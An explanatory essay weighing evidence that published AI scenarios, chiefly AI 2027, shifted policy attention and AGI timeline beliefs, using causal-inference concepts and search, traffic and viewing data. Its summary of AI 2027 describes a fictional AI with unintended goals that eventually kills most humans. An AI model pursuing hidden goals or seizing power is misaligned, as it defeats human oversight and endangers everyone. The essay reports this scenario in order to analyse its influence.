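# Attributing shifts in policy attention and timeline beliefs to published AI scenarios

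## The scenarios and the influence claimed for them

A published AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop, presented as something that could really happen. The scenarios that have drawn the most attention concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Both admirers and critics credit it with making politicians take AGI seriously and changing what people believe about when AGI will arrive. They may be right, but *AI 2027* came out amid a run of new models, company announcements and public warnings that could have had the same effect, and most of the people who vouch for its influence have some stake in the matter.

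### What the scenarios describe

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on forecasting at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who reworked the drafts to make them livelier.

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026 its AI agents gradually improve and begin to speed up the company's own research. Early in 2027 they come close to automating all programming, and China steals the leading model. Each generation of AI then helps to build a better one, a loop known as an intelligence explosion, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, staff find signs that the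 AI's goals are not the ones they meant to give it. A committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each outcome. In the "race" ending the company keeps going, and in 2030 the AIs, which by then run nearly everything, kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, and humanity survives, though very few people hold power.

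*AI 2027* says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims at predictive accuracy. Its authors also hoped to start a broad conversation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in 2026, Lifland said they chose a story because it makes the prospect feel more pressing and real than an abstract argument does, and because more people read to the end. They included the second ending partly so that readers would not think them more certain of doom than they were.

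Two other works come up in the same discussions. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, Aschenbrenner (2024) extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to conclude that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" and that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It is more an argument with dates than a story. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a full scenario, but written as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

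### Why a scenario set in 2027 did not mean a forecast of 2027

A timeline belief is a person's or group's view of when AGI, or some similar milestone, will arrive. Careful forecasters spread probability over many years and then report a single number, usually the median, which is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The median can differ from the mode, which is the single most likely year.

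Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over all later years. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2029, two years later, because the cumulative probability is 45% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029. Forecasts of AGI often have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive much sooner than now but could be decades away.

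*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, which AI Futures Project posted in the first weeks after the scenario's publication, explains that the same gap arises when someone writes a story by choosing likely events. For example, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest might each have a 30% chance. Each is unlikely, so the story leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At least one will probably happen and cause a delay, so a story without any delays moves faster than its authors expect the world to.

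Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team worked on the scenario. He added that other team members had later medians and that readers might treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo recalled that Lifland's median at publication was 2030 or 2032.

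Many readers missed that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later, and in November 2025 the authors added a note saying so to the top of the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the title had helped focus people's attention on dates, more than the team had anticipated, and that some readers focused on 2027 exactly. This complicates any claim that the scenario changed beliefs. A reader who had expected AGI later and came away expecting it in 2027 did change her mind, but to a date earlier than the authors' own medians.

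The milestone a forecast uses matters as much as the statistic it reports. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as any system that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Lifland's working definition is stricter, requiring AI to be better than top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. He also forecasts a lower milestone, AI that can automate coding, which he expects years before AGI. Two people may therefore name different years without disagreeing, and one person may seem to change her mind because an interviewer has asked about a different milestone.

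### What people say the scenarios did

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in AI safety and related fields, has made the plainest claim about mood. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, published in January 2026, Wiblin (2026) looked back at the sudden popularity of short timelines a year earlier and judged of *AI 2027* that the "massive coverage and engagement with that story definitely shifted the vibes as well". He listed it after OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and after predictions of powerful AI within a few years from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In January 2025, three months before *AI 2027* appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI announced that his company knew how to build AGI. Wiblin also thought that the excitement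 "ran a touch ahead of what people actually believed", so his claim is more about mood than about anyone's median forecast.

Lifland goes further, telling AXRP that "many people made updates in the right direction", towards the view that AGI could come quickly. He put the size of the reaction at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and guessed that people who come into AI safety through the scenario understand the danger more clearly than they would have otherwise. He was disappointed that few people wrote alternative scenarios and that those were less exciting than he had hoped.

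Kokotajlo's own claim is more modest and vaguer. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked whom its posts were meant to reach, he answered that the team tried first to be correct, then to put its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, and that approaching specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority". He added that "this strategy seems to have worked historically" and that he was open to being persuaded otherwise, but he did not say what it had achieved. Alexander had written in his announcement that he hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. That was an easy target, since specific objections from unconvinced readers would also meet it.

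Another kind of claim rests on who read the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, describe *AI 2027* as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". Writers on forums where people in AI safety debate strategy have called it a success on the same ground. At its strongest, their argument is that very few people can change a government's course on AI, and most policy papers never reach even one of them. One forum writer added that the detail helps, because the scenario shows the White House taking particular steps and an official can picture himself taking them. Others there have replied that engaging with a text is very different from changing one's priorities because of it, and that only the change in priorities would count for much. The reply seems right, because influence by this route requires a reader in high office, but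 having one does not establish what he does next.

Fortune (2025) made similar claims for *Situational Awareness*, reporting that tech founders and investors urged it on one another and that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, though the article names none of those officials. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, recalled feeling that this was the document some general would read and decide to act on. An AI governance expert told the magazine that the essays were a big achievement but that their ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies. If so, Aschenbrenner contributed the presentation and timing, and officials might soon have heard the ideas from someone else.

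At least one funder has acted on a belief in this influence. Alexander runs a grants programme, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists $30,000 for Bengüsu Özcan, of the Centre for Future Generations, "to raise awareness on AGI among EU policymakers". The funders said they made the grant because the American reception of *AI 2027* had "encouraged" them. Özcan's team had written five scenarios, from slow progress to an intelligence explosion, and was presenting them to European officials. On the project's page at Manifund, a fundraising site, the team claimed that its scenarios had "already influenced thinking" at the OECD, the European Commission and national governments. The final report, dated July 2026, lists briefings, interactive sessions and a study that tested more than forty policy options against the five scenarios, but it gives no evidence that any official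 came to think or act differently.

The boldest claim about the influence of *AI 2027* comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's promises, who regards the scenario as fiction that people mistook for science. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that many of its talking points had "resonated in Washington's talking points" and that the United States had built "our entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea he considers unsound, that AGI is imminent. Unlike most of the scenario's admirers, he also suggests how it gained this influence. He says that popular podcasts took it up and gave critics little room, and that the White House took its cues from the podcasts, though he qualifies this last step with "as far as I can tell". The resemblance between the scenario's language and Washington's is weak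 evidence of influence, since the heads of the AI companies had been telling the same officials for some time that AGI was near.

### Who has a stake in the answer

The authors have an obvious interest in being credited with influence, because a reputation for moving opinion helps a small nonprofit raise money and get a hearing. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* records Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 (Kokotajlo, 2026). Alexander's position is odder, because he helped write *AI 2027*, judged its reception encouraging, and for that reason paid for similar work in Europe. Wiblin's employer, 80,000 Hours, made a video about the scenario that drew a very large audience, so it had a part in any shift in mood the scenario caused.

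Campaigners promoted *AI 2027* from the day it was released. On 3 April 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Larsen had founded, published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), which said policymakers and the public should absorb the new scenario "to understand the need for immediate action". Some officials will have learned about the scenario from campaigners who were also asking them for something. Aschenbrenner's interest is financial. He launched an AGI-themed hedge fund at about the time he released his essays, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune.

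Critics who think a text is harmful also have a reason to present it as influential. Marcus's complaint would have little point if nobody in Washington had listened. Aaronson's fear that people who want the United States to race China will use *Situational Awareness*, whatever its author intended, also assumes that the text is powerful. Fewer people have a motive to understate the effect. They include those who would rather see AI safety money spent on meetings with legislators than on more research and writing. Agreement between supporters and critics that the scenarios were influential is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

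### Attention and belief

The claims above conflate the timeline beliefs already described with policy attention, which is how much lawmakers and officials speak, ask questions, hold hearings and draft bills about a subject, whatever they conclude. For example, "It made Washington take AGI seriously" could refer to either.

Policy attention can rise without any change in beliefs about timelines. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm among members of Congress in September 2026, in the same week that insiders at Anthropic had warned that AI could end humanity. A member could call for urgent action after such a warning without having an opinion on whether AGI will come in 2029 or 2040. The warning also came from people inside a company, so attention can rise without a published scenario. Beliefs can also change without legislators noticing, among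 engineers, investors or students choosing a career. Even an official who comes to expect AGI soon may decide that it is better to say little in public, or that the government should help its companies go faster.

In 2025, policy attention to AGI seems to have grown even as expected timelines lengthened. According to Wiblin, people who follow AI closely pushed their timelines back in the second half of the year, to later than they had been before reasoning models arrived. In December, Negele and colleagues, including Özcan, wrote that AGI had "moved from speculation to the centre of political debate".

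## What it means for a text to cause a change in attention or belief

A political debate has grown if it is larger now than it was before. Showing that *AI 2027* caused part of that growth requires comparing the debate that took place with the one that would have taken place if nobody had published the scenario. Nobody can observe this second debate, called the counterfactual, and most of the difficulty in crediting a scenario with influence comes from having to estimate it.

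### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians write the comparison as a subtraction. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) traces this way of defining causal effects to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Let Y be an outcome measured for anything the cause could act on, such as a reader, a committee or a whole legislature. Y(1) is the value of Y if the scenario is published, and Y(0) is its value if it is not. The causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0).

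Suppose members of a legislature mention AGI 40 times in the month before a scenario comes out and 60 times in a month soon afterwards. A before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 20. But mentions were already climbing and would have reached 55 without the scenario. Then Y(1) is 60, Y(0) is 55 and the scenario's effect is 5 mentions. The other 15 come from whatever was already pushing mentions up.

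If mentions rose to 60 after publication but would have reached 65 without the scenario, its effect was −5. An effect can also be positive when the outcome falls. Expected timelines lengthened in the second half of 2025, but *AI 2027* could still have shortened them, because they might have lengthened more without it.

We could know the figure of 55 only because the case is invented. In a real case, nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit at the same time, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, *AI 2027* was already out by May 2025, so we cannot observe how the US Congress would have behaved that month without it.

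People get round the problem every day by assuming that things would otherwise have stayed as they were. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on credits the switch, because she believes the room would have stayed dark. She would have much less reason to believe that if the light had already been going on and off by itself. Attention to AI was already fluctuating in early 2025, so it is harder to assume that it would have stayed the same without a published scenario.

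The other way around the problem is to compare averages across many people, some of whom read the scenario and some of whom did not, rather than study a single case. This works well if readers are chosen at random. When people choose for themselves whether to read it, the gap between the groups is the effect on readers plus whatever gap would have existed had nobody read the scenario. Suppose readers on average expect AGI in 2031 and non-readers in 2041. If the readers would have said 2033 without reading, the scenario made their average forecast two years earlier. The other eight years come from selection, meaning that readers already differed from non-readers.

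Holland points out that when effects vary a lot from one person to another, the average can be irrelevant to a particular person. That is a problem for the argument that *AI 2027* mattered because a few very powerful people read it, since the argument depends on the effect on those few. We could learn little about how the text affected a vice president from even a sound estimate of its average effect on thousands of ordinary readers.

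The subtraction also requires deciding what would have replaced publication, since, as Holland insists, an effect is always relative to some alternative. *AI 2027* could have gone unpublished, presented the same forecasts in a technical report with no story, or told the same story with 2028 in the title. Lifland's claim that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument concerns the comparison with a technical report, while most claims about Washington seem to concern the comparison with publishing nothing.

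Whichever alternative we compare against, everything before publication has to stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that philosophers typically hold the past fixed up to about the moment of the supposed cause and change only what follows. A fair counterfactual for *AI 2027* therefore keeps OpenAI's reasoning models and Altman's announcement of January 2025. Anyone who imagines a spring with no talk of short timelines has removed too much and will credit the scenario with effects of earlier news.

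A text can also have an effect by making an outcome more likely. If a hearing had a 30% chance of taking place without a scenario and a 50% chance with it, the scenario made a real difference, but the hearing might have taken place anyway.

### From exposure to policy

Defining the outcome Y requires as much care as defining the comparison. A published scenario can lead to exposure, then attention, then belief, and then a change in the law, but each step can occur without the next.

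Exposure means having encountered the scenario, in full or through a video, article or briefing. A legislative aide can watch a video about *AI 2027* and never mention it at work, which is exposure without policy attention. Attention without belief is easy to find. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans in Congress who discussed that September's apocalyptic warnings about AI to dismiss them as a money grab. A count of how often members mention the danger would not distinguish their remarks from those of members who had come to believe the warnings. A senator may come to expect AGI by 2030 without any policy following, because her committee has no say over the matter or her party's leaders will not schedule a vote.

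Governments can also change policy without changing their beliefs about AGI. For example, a legislator with no view about AGI might vote to make companies test their models because testing would also make chatbots safer for children. A large readership is therefore weak evidence that a scenario changed beliefs, and even weaker evidence that it changed laws.

### Common causes and intermediate steps

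A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can move together without one causing the other. A likely confounder here is the set of AGI predictions made by the heads of the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in *AI 2027* that they wrote it to show what the predicted AGI might look like, and legislators could hear the same predictions without a scenario.

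An advance in AI can prompt both a scenario and the political attention that follows it. For example, a company might release a model in January that can do a day of a programmer's work. Forecasters who are impressed by it start writing a scenario, which they publish in April. Legislators hear about the same model from constituents and company lobbyists, and in May they begin asking ministers about AGI. The legislators would have asked the same questions if the forecasters had given up in March, but anyone who looks only at April and May will think that the scenario prompted the questions.

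A concurrent event, such as another model released in late April, can mislead in a simpler way, by raising the outcome at about the time the scenario appears. It can do this even if it had no influence on the authors.

The usual remedy is to hold the other causes constant, for example by comparing periods with similar amounts of AI news. This can go wrong because some apparent rival causes may be mediators, which are steps through which the scenario has its effect. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen, 2018) gives the example of education and happiness. Many studies adjust for income, occupation and marriage and find no effect of education. But education probably affects all three, so the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Studies that follow people over time and account for the order of events do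 find an effect.

The same mistake would understate a scenario's influence. Suppose three of the five extra mentions in the invented legislature came from members who had read newspaper articles about the scenario. An analyst who holds press coverage constant will find an effect of 2 rather than 5, because doing so excludes the three mentions that the scenario caused through the press.

The general rule is to adjust for common causes but not for intermediate steps, and dates help to tell them apart. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) uses the term "confounder" only for variables that come before the exposure. Press coverage of AI in March 2025 can therefore confound the effect of a text published on 3 April, while a May article about that text is a mediator. A total for all AI coverage in May mixes articles about the scenario with articles about new models, and no adjustment to the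 total will separate them.

Some events don't fit a single category. In his Senate testimony of September 2026, three weeks after the Anthropic insiders' warnings, Kokotajlo said there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He also spoke about a recent attack on Hugging Face by a self-styled "Swarm" and quoted a warning from a researcher at OpenAI. If senators invited him because *AI 2027* had made him well known, his testimony is a mediator and counts towards the scenario's effect. But they might have invited him anyway if the insiders' warnings made them want to hear from a former OpenAI employee. Both could easily be true, in which case only part of the testimony's influence is attributable to the text.

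### When something else would have done the same

Suppose a committee chair reads a scenario in April and calls a hearing on AGI. The head of an AI company was due to brief her the following week, and the briefing would have led her to call the same hearing. The scenario therefore had no effect on whether the hearing took place, even though it persuaded her to call it.

The briefing is a case of substitution, in which another text or speaker would have produced the same effect had the scenario not appeared. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) imagines two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, but we still say that Suzy broke the bottle. Lewis calls her throw a preempting cause and Billy's a preempted alternative. *AI 2027* may have been a preempting cause in the same sense, if an executive's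 warning or another essay would soon have had the same effect.

Hall concludes in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, where the second event would not have happened without the first. The other is production, where the first event helps to bring about the second. The chair's hearing does not depend on the scenario, but the scenario helped to produce it. People often judge responsibility by production. *Causation, Influence, and Effluence* gives the example of Pam, who presses a button that electrocutes Vic. A detective would explain Vic's death by what Pam did, and a judge would blame her for it.

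On this view, a text that persuaded people deserves the credit, even if something else would have persuaded them without it. That seems fair to the authors, but it is of little use to a funder deciding whether to pay for another scenario. If the briefing would have persuaded the same people anyway, funding the scenario would have made no difference.

Historians have better reasons to care about production. Lewis observes that they trace chains of causes because, over long periods, what would have happened otherwise becomes too speculative. But a chain does not show how much each link mattered. Hall notes that in the broadest sense of "cause", the Big Bang is among the causes of today's snowfall. In that sense, OpenAI helped cause any hearing that *AI 2027* prompted, because OpenAI once employed Kokotajlo.

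The two answers conflict less when the outcome is defined to include its timing. Lewis takes up a suggestion by the philosopher L. A. Paul that hastening an event is a way of causing it. If the briefing alone would have led to a hearing in July, and the hearing took place in April, the scenario brought it forward by three months. Those three months may seem valuable to someone who expects AGI within two years, but probably not to someone who expects it in 2050.

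Attribution is harder when two causes arrive together and neither preempts the other. This is overdetermination, and Lewis thinks there is no clear answer about which of them is the cause. Suppose a legislature mentions AGI 40 times a month if it hears neither a scenario nor an executive's warning, and 60 times if it hears either one or both. If it hears both, removing either one alone leaves mentions at 60. Anyone who tests the possible causes one at a time will therefore conclude that neither had an effect, even though together they added 20 mentions a month.

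Lewis's answer to such puzzles suggests a practical test. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. Lewis argues that the major caused the advance, because the soldiers would have retreated if he had shouted "Retreat!", whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. One can apply the same test to a speech. If a senator describes a company called OpenBrain, or a committee voting on whether to slow down, a different scenario would have given her a different speech. Such details are good evidence that the text shaped what she said, but much weaker evidence that she would otherwise have said nothing about AGI.

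### Contribution analysis

People who evaluate public programmes face the same difficulty when they cannot run an experiment. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, proposed a method for such cases in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001). In *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief for the agricultural research initiative ILAC, Mayne acknowledged that it may be impossible to say to what extent a programme caused an outcome, and suggested asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference.

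The evaluator first writes down how the programme is supposed to work, including the assumptions behind each step. She then checks that the activities took place, that the expected results followed in order, and that other influences either mattered little or are credited for their part. Where the account is weak, she looks for more evidence and revises it. For a scenario, the steps might be that officials read it, come to think AGI is nearer, and then raise the subject in committee. An official who raised AGI before reading the scenario would not fit this sequence.

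Mayne's brief also distinguishes between what a programme controls, what it can influence directly and what it can influence only indirectly. The AI Futures Project controlled its text and could directly influence the people who read it. Its influence on a bill was at best indirect, and party leaders, companies and voters also had influence, so a claim that the text affected a bill needs more evidence than a claim that it affected readers.

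In *Making causal claims* (2012), Mayne writes that the method can establish a programme as a contributory cause, meaning that it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself but was a necessary part of a package of factors that together were sufficient. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) similarly define the cause of a case of disease as something necessary for the disease to occur when it did, with other conditions held fixed. For example, a scenario, a worried aide and a recent model release might together be enough to prompt a hearing, although the aide and the release alone would not have been.

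This describes how texts influence governments better than a single-cause story does, but it establishes less than it may appear to. The scenario can be a necessary part of one package of causes even if another package, with the executive's briefing in its place, would have produced the same hearing. "The scenario contributed" can therefore be true when Y(1) − Y(0) is zero. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) recounts how Mayne's thinking changed on whether his method could or should answer counterfactual questions. The method is also poorly suited to measuring how large a contribution was. Ton, Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that funders of evaluations want to know this, and they call the easy answer, that nobody can tell them, "not necessarily incorrect". They explore rankings and rough measures instead.

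### The usual argument

People who credit a scenario with changing minds seldom set out their reasoning in full. When they do, or when a reader does it for them, it usually comes to four premises:

1. Attention or belief moved after publication.
2. The people who moved had met the scenario.
3. No concurrent event explains the move.
4. No substitute would have done the same.

The conclusion is that the scenario caused the change. Most public claims about the influence of *AI 2027* offer evidence only for premises 1 and 2, that the mood shifted and that important people read the scenario. Premises 3 and 4 together state the counterfactual, that without the scenario the outcome would have stayed roughly where it was.

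It is too easy to find a measure that rose after a scenario was published, because an admirer can choose among hearings, bills, speeches, searches and forecasts, over a week or a year. VanderWeele and colleagues describe the same danger in medical and social research, where investigators can try many analyses and report the one that gives the result they hoped for. They recommend choosing the analyses for many outcomes at once and reporting every outcome. A group's average can also change without anyone changing their mind if different people answer the second time, which is called a composition effect.

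Premise 2 may have the order of events backwards. People who have begun to worry about AI look for things to read about it, and *AI 2027* is easy to find. VanderWeele and colleagues discuss the same problem with marriage. Married people are happier, but there is evidence both that marriage makes people happier and that happy people are more likely to marry. Separating the two effects requires questioning the same people before and after they marry or, in this case, read the text. Hardly anyone can do this with senior officials, and a minister who says years later which text changed his mind may be wrong.

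Premise 3 wrongly treats explanation as all or nothing. In the invented legislature, other causes accounted for 15 of the 20 extra mentions, but the scenario still had an effect. A defender needs to estimate the part of the rise that other causes don't explain, but there is no separate part to estimate when the causes work only in combination. Suppose a story about AI agents convinces only people who have just seen one at work. Mentions might stay at 40 with the story alone or the new agent alone and reach 60 with both. Removing either one then eliminates all 20 extra mentions, so the separate effects add up to twice the rise.

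Premise 4 is about texts and speeches that never existed, so the evidence for it can only be circumstantial. Lifland was disappointed that few people wrote rival scenarios, which suggests that vivid stories with specific dates were scarce. But something other than a story could have substituted for *AI 2027*, since the alarm in Congress that Solender reported followed warnings from company insiders. A defender can drop the premise and still claim that *AI 2027* did the persuading, but not that Congress would have paid less attention without the scenario.

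## Search, traffic and viewing figures as measures of exposure

Exposure is the step for which a scenario's admirers have numbers. None of these figures, which come from search engines, websites and video platforms, measures how many people have absorbed the story.

### What each figure counts

Google Trends charts interest in a search term without giving the number of searches. Google samples searches, divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results from 0 to 100. The highest point on the chart becomes 100 and every other point a percentage of it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives 5 SEO Insights On Google Trends*.

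Suppose people in some country make 100 million searches a day. In March, 200 of those daily searches contain the words that will become a scenario's title, and on the day after publication 4,000 do. The index rises from 5 to 100, although only one search in 25,000 was for the scenario. Over the same period, daily searches for "AGI" grow from 200,000 to 220,000. On its own chart, "AGI" rises only from 91 to 100, but that is 20,000 extra searches, compared with 3,800 for the scenario. If both terms share a chart, the scenario's peak scores 2.

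The index can rise while searches for the scenario fall. If the country makes only 80 million searches on a public holiday, and 3,600 of them are for the scenario, the scenario's share goes up and the holiday becomes the new peak. A later, higher peak also lowers earlier values. A video that brings 8,000 searches on an ordinary day in July would lower April's value from 100 to 50.

Google Trends shows terms with very few searches as 0 and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. These fluctuations can look like spikes when real searches are scarce. A new title has almost no searches before publication, so a percentage increase from that baseline means very little. Search Engine Journal reports that some marketers ran thousands of searches for obscure phrases to mislead competitors, though Google says it filters out most such activity.

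Wikipedia publishes how many times people load each article, which makes its figures easier to compare over time. But a reader who returns is counted each time, and an article may cover more than the scenario. Wikipedia's article *AI Futures Project* describes both the organisation and *AI 2027*, so some of its readers will have come because they saw Kokotajlo in the news. A website's "unique visitors" are browsers or devices, so someone who opens a page on her phone and again on her laptop usually counts as two. A video view means only that somebody started watching.

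### "AI 2027" and "AGI" as search terms

Someone who searches for "AI 2027" is probably looking for the scenario, although a few people will want other predictions for that year. Hardly anybody would have searched for that title if the scenario hadn't been published, so nearly all the searches are an effect of publishing it. But search data is evidence only that people looked the scenario up, and it leaves out everyone who followed a link or heard about it in a briefing.

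Searches for "AGI" are a closer measure of the public attention that people credit the scenario with raising, but they also reflect responses to new models and executives' predictions. In the United States, AGI also stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on every tax return, and *AI 2027* came out twelve days before the 2025 filing deadline. Trends lets users select a topic instead of a search term, which should exclude most tax searches but not those prompted by other AI news.

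Searches for a scenario's title and searches for "AGI" are more useful together than separately. If both jumped on the same days, and no company had released a model that week, that would be modest evidence that the scenario drew people to the wider subject. If only searches for the title jumped, the most likely explanations would be that the scenario's audience was small or already interested in the subject.

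### The audience for AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that, in the first few weeks, almost a million people visited the scenario's website and 166,000 watched the team's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI Futures Project (2025) also reported about a million unique visitors to the site in a request for donations. The web developers who built the site later put its 2025 traffic at about 5 million unique users and 10 million page views, and they were also raising money at the time.

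If these figures are roughly right, about four-fifths of the visitors came after the first few weeks, so comparing opinion in March 2025 with opinion in May would miss most of the exposure. But the totals may well be too high. The developers warned that AI agents browsing the web had made visitor counts less reliable, and thought the figures for another of their sites overstated its growth that year by about a factor of two.

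Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates other sites' traffic, put the average visit to the scenario's website in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a visitor could read about 700 words in that time, a small part of a text that runs to more than 70 pages as a PDF. But a minority of visitors may have read much more than the average suggests. Ten visits of 25 minutes and ninety of 17 seconds would produce the same figure. Similarweb also estimated that 49% of visits ended after a single page, but some of those visitors may have read one very long page to the end.

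More people encountered the scenario through video. On 9 July 2025, 80,000 Hours released a film about it, Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025). Chana Messinger (2025) of 80,000 Hours reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that by 24 December the film had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time. That is an average of between nine and ten minutes per view, or 29% of the film.

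Messinger acknowledged that her team had no good data on who was watching or whether the film changed what they did. She thought an hour of viewing might be worth anywhere from a three-hundredth to a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On that range, the 1.4 million hours of viewing are worth between about 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading.

It is also unclear how much of this audience the scenario itself attracted. The channel's next film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", reached 2.7 million views without any scenario, so the presenter, the production and YouTube's recommendations must account for some of the first film's success. The comparison is imperfect, because the second film had been out for less time but could draw on subscribers gained from the first. The scenario does seem to attract viewers for other filmmakers too. Messinger noted that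 a BBC film about *AI 2027* did unusually well and that another YouTuber's film about it did about eight times as well as her average.

The developers' best guess was that articles, videos and posts about the scenario had reached around 100 million people. Nobody can check this figure, and adding up audiences counts people more than once if they saw more than one of them.

### Large audiences and powerful readers

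A scenario could reach millions of people without reaching any officials. Such an audience might still matter, because voters can press their representatives, but its size is a poor guide to whether they will. Suppose 5 million Americans watch a film and one in a thousand writes to Congress. Each of the 435 members of the House would receive about 11 letters, which an office might not notice if they arrived over several months. If a campaign group instead got 5,000 viewers in just 20 districts to write in the same week, those members would receive an average of 250 letters each, even though the film's viewing figure would be the same.

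Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President Vance among the readers of *AI 2027*. He would add one to the visitor count, or nothing if an aide printed the text for him. One forum commenter proposed valuing his attention by what political groups would pay to have a vice president read a document and praise it in public. That would be far more than the price of one page view, but it would measure only how much those groups want such a reader.

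Audience figures are more useful for setting an upper limit on a scenario's direct effect on public opinion. If 5 million American adults encountered the scenario, they would make up about 2% of the adult population. Even if one in ten of them changed their answer to a survey question, the national result would move by 0.2 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary poll of a thousand people to detect. An audience of that size could have moved national opinion noticeably only by influencing many others. Audience size does not limit a scenario's influence on a government in this way.

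### When a coin decided the publication date

Audience figures do not show whether publishing something makes people discuss the wider subject more than they would have anyway. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, tested this by persuading American news outlets to choose by coin flip when to publish certain stories.

The three political scientists recruited 48 mostly small outlets, of which 33 took part in the main experiments, including *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *The Progressive*. For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a subject within that area and wrote roughly one article each. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, avoiding, for instance, a week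 with a presidential speech on immigration, and flipped a coin to decide in which week the articles would run. The outlets published them that week, usually on the Tuesday, and promoted them as they normally would. In the other week, they tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.

King and colleagues could not divide Americans into exposed and unexposed groups, because posts on social media can reach anyone. They instead compared whole weeks for the whole country, using a coin flip to decide in which of two weeks the articles would run. Surprise news was therefore equally likely to fall in either week, and the weeks without the articles provide an estimate of the counterfactual. Each experiment involved millions of people but yielded only one comparison. They ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

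On average the outlets published 10.66 articles in the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.72 in the others, so each experiment added about three. Those three articles brought the outlets an estimated 26,720 extra page views and led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the policy area over six days. The effect on Twitter was largest on the first day, when discussion rose by 19%, and had faded to about nothing by the sixth. Part of the rise came from more people posting.

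King and colleagues estimated that the articles added only about 570 posts on their own specific subject, so counting only those posts would have missed about 96% of the extra discussion. A story about protests over one immigration bill, for example, would mostly have prompted posts about immigration in general. If people respond to scenarios in the same way, searches for "AI 2027" will greatly understate the attention it caused, and most of its effect will be in general discussion of AI, where it is hardest to separate from other influences.

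The study's abstract puts the increase in discussion at about 62.7% "relative to a day's volume". The Harvard Gazette omitted that qualifier, reporting that discussion "rose by more than 62 percent". A typical policy area had about 21,000 posts a day, so 13,166 extra posts are 62.7% of one day's discussion but only 10.4% of the discussion over the six days in which they appeared.

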